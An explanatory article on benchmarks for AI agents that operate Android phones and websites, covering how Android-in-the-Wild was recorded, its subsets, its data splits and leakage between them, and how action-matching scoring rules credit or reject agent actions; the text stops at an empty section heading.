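# Benchmarks for AI agents that operate phones and websites: Android-in-the-Wild and its successors

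## What these benchmarks test and how a test is run

These benchmarks measure whether a device-control agent, an AI program that operates a phone or website through its screen much as a person would, can carry out a written instruction. The agent is usually built on a vision-language model (a model that takes in images as well as text). It taps, scrolls and types because most functions of most apps have no programming interface that outside software could use. The intended users in *Android in the Wild* (Rawles, Li and colleagues, 2023) include people with visual or motor disabilities and people whose hands are busy with driving or cooking. Its dataset, Android-in-the-Wild, holds about 715,000 recordings of people carrying out instructions on Android phones, and researchers still explain newer benchmarks by how they differ from it.

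Agents have improved a great deal since then. *Coati* (2026) reports an agent that completes 86.5% of the 116 tasks in AndroidWorld, which runs on a simulated phone, averaged over three trials. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's MAI-UI Team, reports a score of 92.2% on more than 400 tasks on physical phones.

### One instruction, from home screen to result

One instruction in Android-in-the-Wild is "search usb-c to usb-a on ebay". The phone starts on its home screen. The harness, meaning the software around the model, takes a screenshot and passes it to the model with the instruction. The model outputs one action, such as a tap on the Chrome icon near the bottom of the screen. The harness performs the tap, Chrome opens, and the harness takes a new screenshot. Continuing one action at a time, the model taps the address bar, types "ebay.com" and presses enter. When eBay's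 page loads, a cookie notice may cover half of it, and the model has to close it. The model then taps the search box, types the name of the cable, presses enter and gets a list of products. Finally, it has to detect that it has finished and issue a special action that declares the task complete.

That makes nine actions with the cookie notice and eight without. Another person might have typed the whole request into Google and followed a link to eBay, or opened the eBay app. All of these routes are valid, which accounts for much of the difficulty in scoring agents.

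### The parts of a test

Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, give a notation that fits nearly every test of this kind. The agent receives an instruction *i*. At each time *t* the device is in some state *s<sub>t</sub>*, which covers everything running on it, but the agent gets only a partial view, the observation *o<sub>t</sub>*. A screenshot, for example, shows the app in front and none of the processes behind it. The agent then picks an action *a<sub>t</sub>*:

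*a<sub>t</sub>* ~ π(· | *o<sub>t</sub>*, *i*)

Here π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and the "~" means the choice can involve chance. Most agents also need some memory of earlier screens and actions. For example, an agent comparing prices in two shops has to remember the first price after leaving that page. An episode is the full sequence of observations and actions. It ends when the agent has fulfilled the instruction or reached the step limit.

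Some instructions list the controls to use, such as "Tap Network & internet. Click Wi-Fi." Others name only the goal, such as "turn on airplane mode", so the agent has to plan the steps itself. In *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) wrote both versions of all 169 tasks in GraceBench, their test on physical phones, to separate problems with planning from problems with single steps.

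The agent sees a screenshot, a text tree that describes the elements on the screen, or both. Android's text tree is called the view hierarchy, and a web page's is called the DOM (Document Object Model). In both, elements can contain other elements, as a form contains a text box and a button. For each element, the view hierarchy can give its type, identifier and text, and whether it responds to a tap. An agent with a tree can select the element labelled "Search" directly, while an agent with only a screenshot has to work out from appearance that a grey rectangle with a magnifying glass is a search box, then give coordinates inside it.

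The harness also fixes the list of permitted actions, and these lists differ considerably. GraceBench allows seven: click, swipe, type, enter, back, wait and complete. It leaves out the home button because every task stays within one app. The MAI-UI Team's agent can also double-click, long-press, drag and open an app by name. Outside the graphical interface, it can run shell commands, call external services and ask the user questions, for instance before a payment. An agent that can open an app by name doesn't have to find the icon, so the same task may be easier for it than for an agent that can't. Some models answer in words, such as "click submit button", and the harness then has to convert the phrase into screen coordinates, which researchers call grounding.

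The step limit stops an agent that keeps repeating actions without making progress. GraceBench sets it at 15 actions. A tight limit also fails an agent that would have completed the task by a longer route, so choosing the limit partly means deciding how much inefficiency to allow.

In the last part of a test, a rule, a program or a judge scores the episode. The evidence available for scoring depends on whether the agent's actions were actually carried out on a device.

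### Recordings and live devices

A recorded test uses screens saved while a person carried out the instruction, each stored with the action the person took next. The agent gets the instruction and a stored screen, often with some of the earlier steps, and proposes an action. The scoring program compares the proposal with the person's action, then moves on to the next stored screen whatever the agent proposed. If the agent picks the wrong icon on the home screen in the eBay search, the next screen still shows Chrome open.

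Researchers usually call this offline evaluation. It needs no phone, it can do no damage, and anyone can repeat it on identical screens years later. Rawles and colleagues, who chose it for Android-in-the-Wild, described it as "cheaper and reproducible at the expense of accuracy". Zhang and colleagues criticized it more sharply, arguing that it reduces device control to imitating one path and ignores other valid paths and the agent's ability to recover after a mistake. Both points seem right. A recorded test measures whether an agent would do what a particular person did next, which is related to finishing the task but not the same as finishing it.

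In a live test, or online evaluation, the agent acts on a running device or website, and every action changes what it sees next. If a mistaken tap opens the wrong app, the agent has to get out of it. This measures what a user would care about, but it requires running a device and preparing accounts and apps, and the test conditions are hard to keep constant.

Most live phone tests deal with that last problem by using an emulator, a program that runs Android on an ordinary computer as if it were a phone. An emulator can go back to a saved snapshot. In *KnowU-Bench*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) start every task from the same snapshot, clear leftovers such as the interaction history, and set the phone's clock by hand where the task depends on the time. Mistakes on an emulator are also mostly harmless, though an agent logged in to a real shop could presumably still buy something.

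The MAI-UI Team observes that a model that does well in an emulator often fails on real phones, where it meets more varied layouts, permission requests and interruptions. Tests on physical phones and public websites are more realistic, but testers can't return a live site such as eBay to an earlier state. Because the apps and sites change over time, which is called drift, two live runs a month apart may not be the same test.

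### Three ways to reach a verdict

Action matching compares each of the agent's actions with the recorded human one. It requires only the recording and gives partial credit for a half-correct episode, but it penalizes an agent that reaches the goal by another route. For example, Rawles and colleagues note that the back button in the phone's navigation bar and the back button inside an app often do the same thing, yet a rule based on distance across the screen counts them as different actions.

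A person, or an AI model acting as a judge, can instead look through the screenshots of a live run and decide whether the agent did what the instruction required. This works for any route the agent takes, and for apps and websites whose inner workings the test's designers cannot access. However, the judge can make mistakes and has only what appeared on the screen to go on. For the eBay search, a judge would probably do well, since the results page shows both the shop and the search phrase. It may be harder to tell whether a message was actually sent or is still in a queue.

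A state check uses a program to read the device's files, databases or settings after the run, instead of looking at the screen. If the instruction was to set an alarm for seven, the program looks for an alarm at seven. It gives the same answer for the same final state, whatever route the agent took, but someone has to write a check for each kind of task, and the task has to leave a trace that the program can read. AndroidWorld works this way, and *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes its verdicts as free of noise because they come from the system's internals. That may overstate their reliability, since a check tests only the conditions its programmer thought to include. A search on a public shop's website changes little on the phone itself, which is one reason live web tests rely on judges.

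Checks on the final state also don't show how the agent reached it. Zhang and colleagues built GraceBench around the complaint that an agent that goes straight to the goal gets the same mark as one that first loops through the same two screens. The loop may not matter much to someone who only wants the alarm set, but a detour that sends an email matters more.

Tests can mix these methods. Chen and colleagues score each task in KnowU-Bench as

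*S* = λ*S*<sub>rule</sub> + (1 − λ)*S*<sub>judge</sub>

where *S*<sub>rule</sub> comes from a program that checks verifiable facts, *S*<sub>judge</sub> comes from a language model with a written marking scheme, and λ lies between 0 and 1. A task with a fully checkable outcome gets λ = 1. A purely semantic one gets λ = 0. For a request such as ordering lunch to suit a particular user's tastes, λ falls as more of the requirements depend on those tastes.

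### Datasets before Android-in-the-Wild

This line of work began with web pages. For *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) paid workers to write questions and demonstrate how to answer them on real websites, and stored the web traffic so that the sites could be replayed offline. The same project produced MiniWoB, a set of small synthetic pages. Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) extended it into MiniWoB++ in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*. Each MiniWoB++ task is a page of 160 by 210 pixels with a goal in text, such as ticking the named checkboxes or forwarding an email. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the page scored each episode automatically, returning +1 at the end for success and −1 otherwise. The agent acted on the DOM by choosing an element to click, or an element and a piece of the instruction to type into it.

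*Mapping Natural Language Instructions to Mobile UI Action Sequences* (Li, He and colleagues, 2020) introduced PixelHelp, a benchmark of phone tasks. Its instructions come from Google's help pages for Pixel phones. People followed them on an emulator while a logger recorded each touch and each view hierarchy. The dataset excludes tasks that involve a physical button, which an emulator does not have. It contains 187 tasks of two to eight steps, with a median of four, all reserved for testing.

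MoTIF, a larger dataset, was introduced in *A Dataset for Interactive Vision-Language Navigation with Unknown Command Feasibility* (Burns, Arsan and colleagues, 2022). It contains 4,707 demonstrations in 125 apps, collected from workers who operated physical phones through a website. One group wrote the commands and another tried to carry them out, sometimes in a different app from the one the command was written for. For example, workers were asked to "open settings and clear search history" in Spotify, which only let them delete the cache. The workers judged 3,337 of the demonstrations feasible. (Rawles and colleagues treat all 4.7 thousand as feasible, which looks like a misreading.) Burns and colleagues also gathered at least five demonstrations for each pairing of task and app, partly because people complete some tasks in different ways.

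*AndroidEnv* (Toyama, Hamel and colleagues, 2021) provides software, rather than recordings, that lets learning programs control an Android emulator only through its touchscreen. The agent receives the screen's pixels and sends back a position (*x*, *y*), with each coordinate between 0 and 1, and one of three signals: touch, lift or repeat. A touch followed by a lift at the same spot makes a tap, and a line of touches makes a scroll. Android keeps running while the agent computes an action, so a slow agent can turn an intended tap into a long press. A phone has no built-in tasks, so the researcher supplies a file that specifies which apps to install, when to reset and what earns a reward. Rawles and colleagues later used the same interface to record people using Android.

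By then researchers had fairly well-established complaints about the older material. Burns and colleagues objected that MiniWoB's pages were handmade HTML, and that most PixelHelp commands concerned the phone's own controls and needed only clicks. Toyama and colleagues valued apps by outside developers because researchers who build the test environment themselves can end up fitting it to the agent.

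Instructions should state goals because a user who can list every button to press hardly needs the agent. Rawles and colleagues counted MiniWoB++ among the datasets with step-by-step commands. This is only partly fair, since the example goal in Liu and colleagues' MiniWoB++ paper is "Forward Bob's message to Alice".

Pixel input was harder to justify, because text trees make the agent's job easier. But the trees are often poor or missing. Rawles and colleagues point out that on Android only apps registered as accessibility tools may read the view hierarchy, and that it omits web content shown inside apps and anything an app draws directly onto a canvas. Even Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of recorded tasks on real websites, still supplied the DOM alongside the screen. In *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* (2022), Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues also objected to actions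 that go through the tree, because an agent can then click an element that is not visible on the page, which no person could do, and it cannot drag. They gave their agent a mouse and keyboard instead, but still let it read the DOM. Android-in-the-Wild replaces the tree with text and icon labels that software detected in the screenshots, though Rawles and colleagues concede that these are noisier and less complete than a good text tree.

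## How Android-in-the-Wild was recorded and what its five subsets contain

Rawles and colleagues built Android-in-the-Wild in two stages. Paid contractors, called raters, first carried out whole tasks on emulated phones while software logged the screens and actions. Raters then watched the recordings and wrote new instructions for short stretches of them. The whole tasks make up four subsets (Google Apps, Install, Web Shopping and General), and the short stretches make up a fifth, Single.

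### Recording a task

The researchers wrote some of the instructions for whole tasks themselves. They took others from PixelHelp, keeping only those that seemed achievable, and generated more with a language model. Before starting, raters read a detailed guide, watched a video tutorial and made test recordings.

Each rater got a random instruction and a random starting screen. In one example from the paper, the instruction is to open Google Play services, but the phone shows a welcome page in Gmail, so the right first action is to go to the home screen. Because of the random starts, raters had to show how to reach the relevant app, which made the recorded routes more varied.

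Raters worked at a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard, and a mouse click counted as a touch. The recording software had its own buttons for Home, Back and Enter, and raters had to type into a separate text field instead of tapping letters on the phone's keyboard. A search phrase is therefore one action in the data, while a person holding a phone might make twenty taps to enter it. The researchers asked raters to imagine doing the task on a friend's phone and to avoid unrelated clicks and unnecessary scrolling, so the recordings are probably tidier than ordinary phone use, with fewer mistakes from which an agent could learn to recover.

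The software sampled the raters' actions ten times a second. For each press of the mouse, it stored the point where the virtual finger touched the screen and the point where it lifted. Rawles and colleagues call this pair a "dual-point" gesture. Positions are fractions of the screen, as in AndroidEnv, but with the vertical coordinate first. The gesture counts as a tap if

√((*y*<sub>lift</sub> − *y*<sub>touch</sub>)² + (*x*<sub>lift</sub> − *x*<sub>touch</sub>)²) ≤ 0.04

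and as a scroll or drag otherwise. Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *You Only Look at Screens*, give an example of each. A touch and a lift both at (0.7761, 0.7089) make a tap towards the lower right of the screen. A touch at (0.1898, 0.4477) and a lift at (0.8242, 0.4077) are about 0.64 apart, so the finger has dragged from near the top to near the bottom.

This format discards the path between the two points but keeps enough detail for sliders, calendars and sideways carousels. When Zhang and Zhang reduced that detail by replacing every scroll with one of four fixed gestures and rounding tap positions to four decimal places, their agent's step accuracy rose from 70.2% to 74.3%. The gain may partly reflect the scoring, since action matching checks only whether a scroll is vertical or horizontal.

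The other possible actions are typing, pressing back, home or enter, and ending the task as "complete" or "impossible". Raters chose "impossible" when the phone could not do what the instruction required, such as turning on a flashlight that an emulator does not have or showing starred emails without an internet connection. If the instruction was to turn Wi-Fi off and it was already off, they chose "complete".

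An ending records only what the rater believed, and Rawles and colleagues inspected only some of the recordings by hand. Later checks found many mistakes. In *Android in the Zoo*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked at 15 recordings of the instruction "check the settings for the spotify app" and found that 13 never open Spotify. Some of those raters may have understood the instruction to mean Android's own settings page for the app. In a larger sample of 7,180 episodes, their annotators accepted 5,147 (72%) as successful. They drew the sample evenly across instructions in some subsets and across product or task types in others, so the error rate for the whole dataset could be quite different.

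Annotators for *AMEX* (2024), a later dataset of annotated Android screens, also re-examined parts of the test data and found wrong actions and repeated screenshots. In a group of episodes where the agent under test often disagreed with the recordings, the errors were mainly in the recordings. When a test scores agents against recordings, such errors can make an agent lose points for a correct action.

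### Making short tasks from long recordings

Rawles and colleagues took single-step tasks from the existing recordings of whole tasks, because recording a step separately would have meant first getting the phone to the right screen. "Go to next week", for example, makes sense only if the calendar is already open in its week view. The researchers showed raters the screens and actions of a whole task and asked them to pick out at least three short sequences, of around two to five screens each, and write an instruction for each. This method is called hindsight language relabelling, because the instruction is written after the actions have been recorded.

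Raters had to name a result in their descriptions and avoid words such as "click", "tap" and "scroll", so they would write "disable airplane mode" instead of "tap airplane mode". The researchers reasoned that a program could easily produce the more mechanical wording.

Most of the sequences in Single come from Web Shopping recordings, and only 560 come from Google apps and various other apps and websites. The subset's name is a little misleading, because an instruction can take more than one action, as in "Close the pop-up then add first item to cart". The average Single episode has about three screens.

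### What the recordings leave out

Rawles and colleagues list several limits of the data. All the instructions are in English, and the raters are not a representative sample of the world's population. The raters used a mouse, which may produce different patterns of use from a touchscreen. The recordings cover phones only, mostly Google's Pixel models, running Android 10 to 13.

To protect privacy, the researchers recorded raters rather than real users doing their own tasks, and told the raters not to enter personal information. The instructions are therefore guesses by researchers, raters and a language model about what people would want from an agent.

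The dataset also shows apps and websites only as they looked on the day of recording. As the real ones change, a good score may become a poorer guide to how an agent would do on the current versions. The range of Android versions captures some of these changes in Google's own apps, but much less of how a shop's website changes from year to year.

### Five very unequal subsets

The table gives the counts that Rawles and colleagues report, with two averages calculated from their totals.

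| Subset | Kind of task | Episodes | Instructions | Screens per episode | Episodes per instruction |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Google Apps | Gmail, Calendar, Photos, Settings and similar | 625,542 | 306 | 7.8 | 2,044 |
| Install | Installing, removing and logging in to apps | 25,760 | 688 | 9.7 | 37 |
| Web Shopping | Searching and using the cart on shopping sites | 28,061 | 13,473 | 13.0 | 2.1 |
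| General | Questions and miscellaneous web and app tasks | 9,476 | 545 | 9.0 | 17 |
| Single | Short sequences, mostly from Web Shopping | 26,303 | 15,366 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| All | | 715,142 | 30,378 | 8.0 | 24 |

Google Apps has 87% of the episodes but 1% of the instructions, so most of the 715,000 recordings show people repeating the same 306 tasks, about two thousand times each. General has just over 1% of the episodes, and Web Shopping has about 4%.

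A score pooled over all episodes would mainly measure Google Apps, so Rawles and colleagues score each subset separately and then average the results. Because of the same imbalance, Zhang and Zhang used only a tenth of the Google Apps training data when they trained one agent on all five subsets, which also reduced computation by about 80%. A more recent training collection, described in *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* (2026), includes 10,048 samples from Google Apps, after removal of noisy pages and duplicates.

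The screens per episode give a rough idea of task length, because each screen comes with one action and the last action is the declaration that the task is over. A typical General task takes about nine screens and a typical Web Shopping task about thirteen, which leaves more room for a mistake. (Rawles and colleagues give an average of 6.5 steps for the whole dataset, against the 8.0 screens per episode that follow from their totals. They presumably count steps differently.)

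General has about 17 recordings of each instruction, which can show how different people reach the same goal from different starting screens. Web Shopping has many more instructions but only about two recordings of each, so it provides much less evidence about alternative routes.

Web Shopping is also less varied than its 13,473 instructions suggest. Zhang, Wu and colleagues found that many of them repeat a few templates with a different product filled in. They list six templates for Amazon alone, which together cover 507 instructions and 701 episodes. One of these, which accounts for 110 instructions, has the user empty the cart, search for a product, select the first result, add it to the cart and check out. Similar templates appear for Best Buy, eBay, Costco and Walmart. *MobileGUI-RL* (2025), which used these tasks in live tests, also reports many duplicates in Web Shopping and a final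 set of 150 unique tasks.

### What General and Web Shopping ask for

Many instructions in the General subset are questions, such as "How much does a 2 bedroom apartment rent cost in San Francisco?" from Rawles and colleagues, and "What's on the menu at Burger King?" from *DigiRL* (2024), a project that trained agents on live emulators. Others name an app, as in "play the new Taylor Swift video on YouTube".

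When the instruction is a question, it usually doesn't mention an app or website, so the agent has to decide where to look. It then has to word a search and recognize the answer when it appears. The agent has no action for replying to the user, so the episode ends with the answer on the screen. Raters can reasonably disagree about when to stop. For "What's a good restaurant in New York?", one rater might stop at the list of search results and another might open a restaurant's page.

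A Web Shopping instruction such as "add jbl flip 4 to the cart on bestbuy" settles most of this in advance, because it names both the shop and the product. The difficulty is carrying out a longer sequence accurately. The agent has to search the shop's site, as in the eBay example, choose from the results and find the button that adds the item to the cart. If the instruction begins with emptying the cart, the agent also has to remember that it has done so, or it may remove the product it just added. The end point is clearer than in General, since the product is either in the cart or not.

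In some Install tasks, the agent must install a named app if it is missing, then enter a supplied username and password. In others, it must help with a forgotten password.

### Five ways of dividing the data

Rawles and colleagues divided the data into training, validation and test sets in five ways. The standard split assigns episodes at random, with 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing. The other four splits each keep something out of training to test how well an agent handles it.

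For the unseen Android version split, the researchers trained on recordings from Android 10, 11 and 12 and tested on Android 13. The same instruction can still appear in both the training and test sets, on phones that look somewhat different.

The unseen subject and unseen verb splits concern the wording of instructions. Keeping identical instructions together would not have been enough, because two instructions can differ by only a word. The researchers therefore gave a language model a few worked examples and had it replace parts of each instruction with blanks. "Add jbl flip 4 to the cart on bestbuy" and "add acer nitro to the cart on target" both become

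add {subject1} to the cart on {subject2}

and every episode with this template goes into the same part of the data. For the verb split, the model blanked out the verb instead, so "open the shopping cart" and "view the shopping cart" stay together.

The names of these two splits are confusing. In the unseen subject split, the model blanked out the subjects, so an agent may well have seen both the product and the shop in training, but it has not seen the rest of the sentence.

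The model extracted 6,111 subject templates and 22,122 verb templates from 30,378 instructions, an average of about five instructions per subject template and 1.4 per verb template. The verb split is therefore only slightly stricter than a split by exact instruction.

The unseen domain split keeps whole apps and websites out of training. The researchers identified each website from the instruction and each app from its name. The paper is inconsistent about which subsets the split includes. Its text describes a domain split for General and excludes Single, but its results include a score for Single and none for General.

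New apps and websites seem to be harder for an agent than new wording. The researchers' best agent, trained from scratch to imitate the recordings, averaged 73.1% step accuracy on the standard split. It scored 70.4% on unseen verbs, 68.5% on unseen subjects, 63.2% on the unseen Android version and 59.7% on unseen domains. The unseen-domain average covers only three subsets, so it is not strictly comparable with the others.

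### The same instructions in training and test data

The standard split shuffles episodes without regard to their instructions. Suppose an instruction has *n* recordings, each with an 80% chance of going into the training part. If one of them lands in the test part, the chance that at least one of the others is in the training part is

1 − 0.2<sup>*n*−1</sup>

If a test instruction has two recordings, about the average for Web Shopping, the chance that the agent saw it in training is 80%. With 17 recordings, the average for General, the chance is almost exactly 100%. These figures are approximate because the number of recordings varies between instructions, but an agent tested on General must have seen nearly all of the instructions before.

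Zhang, Wu and colleagues found almost the same distribution of instructions in the training, validation and test splits, which they called a serious data leakage problem. *DigiRL* lists 545 General tasks in its training set, which is every instruction in the subset.

*Hi-Agent* (2025), which describes an agent with separate planning and acting models, reports a much smaller overlap of 6.25% for General and 5.21% for Web Shopping. These figures compare only the first 96 training instructions with the first 96 test instructions. This is fair for an agent trained on just those 96, but it gives little information about the overlap in the full dataset.

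In *SeeClick*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) divided the data again to remove the repeats. They took all the instructions from General (545), Install (688) and Google Apps (306), and 700 each from Web Shopping and Single. They kept one episode per instruction, then used 80% of the instructions for training and the rest for testing. This leaves 109 test episodes in General and 140 in Web Shopping. Their agent, also called SeeClick, works from screenshots alone. Its average step accuracy was 76.2% on the original split and 59.3% on the new one, and it fell by at least 13 points in every subset.

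The new division has about 2,350 training episodes, compared with about 572,000 in the original. An agent would probably do worse with so little data even if the test instructions were familiar, so memorized instructions may not account for the whole 17-point difference.

Repeated instructions seem to have helped Rawles and colleagues' agent mainly on Google Apps, where it had about two thousand recordings of each task. Its step accuracy there fell from 75.7% on the standard split to 48.4% on unseen subjects. On General and Web Shopping, accuracy rose by one or two points, but the two test sets contain different episodes, so such small changes mean little.

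Cheng and colleagues were still right to want a test on new instructions. Their test excludes exact repeats of training instructions but not near repeats, which are common in Web Shopping. An agent can train on adding a speaker to the cart at Best Buy and then be tested on adding a laptop to the cart at Target. The unseen subject split would put those two instructions in the same set.

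## Scoring an agent by matching recorded human actions

Whichever split researchers use, they need a rule for when an agent's action matches the recorded one. They can't require identical coordinates, because two people who tap the same button rarely touch the same pixel. Rawles and colleagues wrote a rule that tolerates such differences, released its code, and used it to score the first agents on Android-in-the-Wild.

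### The original rule

Two actions can match only if they have the same type, such as typing or pressing home. For two taps, at least one of these conditions must also hold:

- The taps lie within 14% of the screen of each other.
- Both taps fall inside the same box around a piece of text or an icon, after the scoring program enlarges the box to 240% of its size.

Two scrolls match if they have the same main axis, vertical or horizontal.

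Because positions are fractions of the screen, the first condition for taps is

√((*y*<sub>1</sub> − *y*<sub>2</sub>)² + (*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>)²) ≤ 0.14

On a screen of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels, this allows a tap to land up to 151 pixels to the side of the recorded one, or 336 pixels above or below it, an area of about 6% of the screen. Enlarging the detected boxes presumably allows for buttons that extend well beyond their labels.

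The rule accepts many wrong actions, especially in lists and menus. *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a settings screen on which the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth switches are 226 pixels apart. That is roughly a tenth of the height of a typical phone screen, so a tap on the Wi-Fi switch would match a recorded tap on the Bluetooth switch. Scrolls in opposite directions also match, so an agent gets credit for swiping a calendar back to last week when the person swiped forward to next week. The published rule has no condition on typed text, so as written, typing "pizza" into eBay's search box would match typing "usb-c to usb-a".

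Matching also rejects some correct actions. For example, an agent may tap an app's back arrow where the rater pressed the system's back button. The two buttons are in different places, but the agent fails before the program compares positions, because the dataset stored presses of Back in the recording software as a separate type of action.

### Step accuracy and complete match

Suppose an episode has *n* steps. Let *m<sub>t</sub>* be 1 if the agent's action at step *t* matches the recorded one, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

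step accuracy = (*m*<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub> + … + *m<sub>n</sub>*) / *n*

complete match = *m*<sub>1</sub> × *m*<sub>2</sub> × … × *m<sub>n</sub>*

Complete match is therefore 1 if every action matches and 0 otherwise. Both measures come from the 2020 paper that introduced PixelHelp.

As an invented example, take the instruction "turn off Bluetooth", starting from the home screen. Positions are (vertical, horizontal).

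| Step | Person | Agent | Match |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scrolls to open the list of apps | Same | Yes |
| 2 | Taps Settings | Same | Yes |
| 3 | Taps "Connected devices" at (0.42, 0.50) | Taps the search bar at (0.15, 0.50) | No |
| 4 | Taps the Bluetooth switch | Same | Yes |
| 5 | Declares the task complete | Same | Yes |

Searching for "Bluetooth" within Settings would have worked on a live phone, with a couple of extra actions. But the two taps are 0.27 apart, so the program marks step 3 wrong. The agent then continues from the next screen in the person's recording, where the Bluetooth switch is already in view. Its step accuracy is 4/5, or 80%, and its complete match is 0.

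Suppose a second agent does everything the person did, except that at step 3 it taps "Apps", the next row down, at (0.51, 0.50). This is a mistake, but the tap is only 0.09 from the recorded one, so the agent still gets 100% step accuracy and a complete match.

Complete match gets much harder as episodes get longer. Li, Bishop and colleagues trained a version of PaLM 2, a Google language model, on their own recordings. It matched every step in 21.3% of five-step episodes but only 7.6% of six-step ones, although its accuracy on single steps stayed between 64% and 71%.

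There are also two ways to average step accuracy over a test set. Suppose an agent gets both steps right in a two-step episode and 9 of 18 steps right in a longer one. Averaging the two episode scores gives 75%, while pooling all 20 steps gives 55%. Rawles and colleagues average the episode scores, which gives short episodes as much weight as long ones. Several later tests pool the steps instead.

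### The 2023 baselines

Rawles and colleagues tested two kinds of agent. The first was trained to imitate the recordings. It received the instruction and the text and icons detected on the screen, and one version also received the two previous screens and actions. The second was PaLM 2, prompted without training on the dataset. Its harness turned the detected text and icons into a numbered list, and PaLM 2 chose an action. The better version also received its earlier actions and five worked examples with written reasoning.

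| Step accuracy (%) | Standard | Unseen Android version | Unseen subject | Unseen verb | Unseen domain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Imitation, no history | 68.7 | 59.2 | 64.2 | 66.4 | 52.2 |
| Imitation, with history | 73.1 | 63.2 | 68.5 | 70.4 | 59.7 |
| PaLM 2, no examples | 30.9 | 31.6 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 25.3 |
| PaLM 2, five examples | 39.6 | 29.5 | 44.4 | 41.7 | 35.8 |

Adding history raised the score by 4.4 points on the standard split and 7.5 on unseen domains. The PaLM 2 figures are less precise because the researchers ran that model on only 288 random episodes per split to save computation. The 95% confidence interval for its 39.6% score is 33.9% to 45.5%.

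PaLM 2 was also limited to tapping the elements in its numbered list, while the raters could tap anywhere. In 33% of the standard test episodes, at least one recorded tap fell on no detected element, so PaLM 2 could not reproduce it, however well it understood the task. The 14% tolerance might occasionally have allowed a tap on a nearby listed element to count as a match. On the actions available to it, PaLM 2 scored 58%.

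If unavailable actions always scored zero, these figures would mean that PaLM 2 had no way to make about a third of the recorded actions, since 39.6/58 is about 0.68. That seems too many for stray taps alone. The prompts printed in the paper also offer no enter key and no way to declare a task finished, although recordings of whole tasks end with such a declaration, and these omissions may account for much of the rest. Whatever the cause, the 33-point gap between the two kinds of agent exaggerates the difference in how well they chose actions.

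### The original human check

Rawles and colleagues had a person assess the imitation agent with history to see whether matching was a fair substitute for watching an agent work. They used the Google Apps subset, which had the most training data, and checked an average of 86.5 episodes for each of four splits. They left out the unseen-domain split because the subset covers too few apps. An episode passed only if every action was correct and the agent reached the goal.

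Automated complete match was lower than the figure from human evaluation, as expected when a task has several valid routes. Step accuracy tended to track the human evaluation figure across splits. The agent usually got the early steps right and made more errors later, and the researchers considered step accuracy most reliable for short tasks.

Android in the Wild describes complete match as a lower bound on true success. This held in the paper's sample, but the matching rule doesn't guarantee it, as the tap on "Apps" shows. A more tolerant rule, or an agent that makes many near misses, could push the complete-match score above the success rate found by the human evaluator. The evidence that step accuracy tracks success is also fairly weak, because it comes from one agent and four splits in the most repetitive subset. The evaluator also failed any episode with a wrong action, even if the agent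 then recovered.

### How later tests changed the rule

Later recorded tests mostly kept the basic method and changed what counts as a match.

| Dataset | Taps | Typed text | Scrolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android-in-the-Wild | Within 14% of the screen, or in the same enlarged box | No condition | Same axis |
| AndroidControl | Inside the target element's box | Must match | Same direction |
| Android in the Zoo | Position must match | Must match | Same direction |
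| GUI-Odyssey (2024 version) | Within 14% of the screen | Must be similar | Same direction |

AndroidControl is Li, Bishop and colleagues' dataset of 15,283 demonstrations in 833 apps. It includes each screen's accessibility tree, a text tree that gives the boundaries of buttons and switches. The scoring rule can therefore require an agent's tap to land inside the element the person tapped, as it would have to on a real phone, so a tap on the Wi-Fi switch no longer counts as a tap on the Bluetooth one. The rule also treats the system's back action as equal to tapping an on-screen "Back" button, and opening an app by name as equal to tapping an element with that name. These two exceptions prevent some unfair rejections, but a programmer has to anticipate each one. Because the rule needs an element's boundaries, the researchers discarded steps in which the person's tap hit no listed element.

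The extra conditions matter because a rule that checked only the type of action would count some wrong actions as correct. When Li, Bishop and colleagues' best trained agent chose the right type of action from a high-level instruction, it also had the right direction for 90.6% of scrolls, the right target for 76.2% of taps, and the right details for 75.9% of typing actions.

Typed text is difficult to score because small differences can matter a great deal or not at all. *See, Think, Act* (2025), which trains agents to handle on/off switches, ignores capital letters and surrounding spaces, then requires the text to be identical. This would reject "usb c to usb a" for the eBay search, even though eBay would probably return much the same products. *GUIOdyssey* (2024), which introduced the GUI-Odyssey dataset of tasks that span several apps, uses a similarity score with a threshold of 0.5. For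 two texts *p* and *g*, the usual formula is

similarity = 1 − *d*(*p*, *g*) / max(|*p*|, |*g*|)

where *d* is the number of single-character edits that turn one text into the other and |*p*| is the length of *p*. (The paper's wording accepts text *below* the threshold, which must be a slip.) "Usb-c to usb-c" differs from "usb-c to usb-a" in one character out of 14, so its similarity is 0.93 and it passes comfortably. It is also the wrong cable.

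Papers also differ in what they mean by 14%. For one of its measures, *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) accepts taps within 14% of the screen's width in every direction. On a 1,080 by 2,400 pixel screen, this accepts less than half the area that the original rule does. The Wi-Fi tap, 226 pixels from the Bluetooth switch, would pass the original rule but fail this one. *See, Think, Act* calls the usual 14% "overly permissive" for switches and allows only 4% when it has no element box.

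A dataset's scoring rule can also change over time. *AnchorGUI* (Jin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the official GUI-Odyssey rule as requiring a tap to land in a marked target region, whereas the 2024 paper accepted any tap within 14% screen distance of the recorded one. Scores from the two periods may not be comparable.

These changes don't help the agent that used the search bar in Settings, because each rule still compares its tap with one person's choice. *MobiBench* (2025) instead lists several acceptable actions for each screen and counts an agent's action as correct if it matches any of them. One of its prompts tells a language model to extract all possible actions, "not just a single path to the goal", and to list tapping a search field alongside typing into it. This should make scoring fairer, provided the list is complete and excludes actions that don't advance the task.

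### The same agent under different rules

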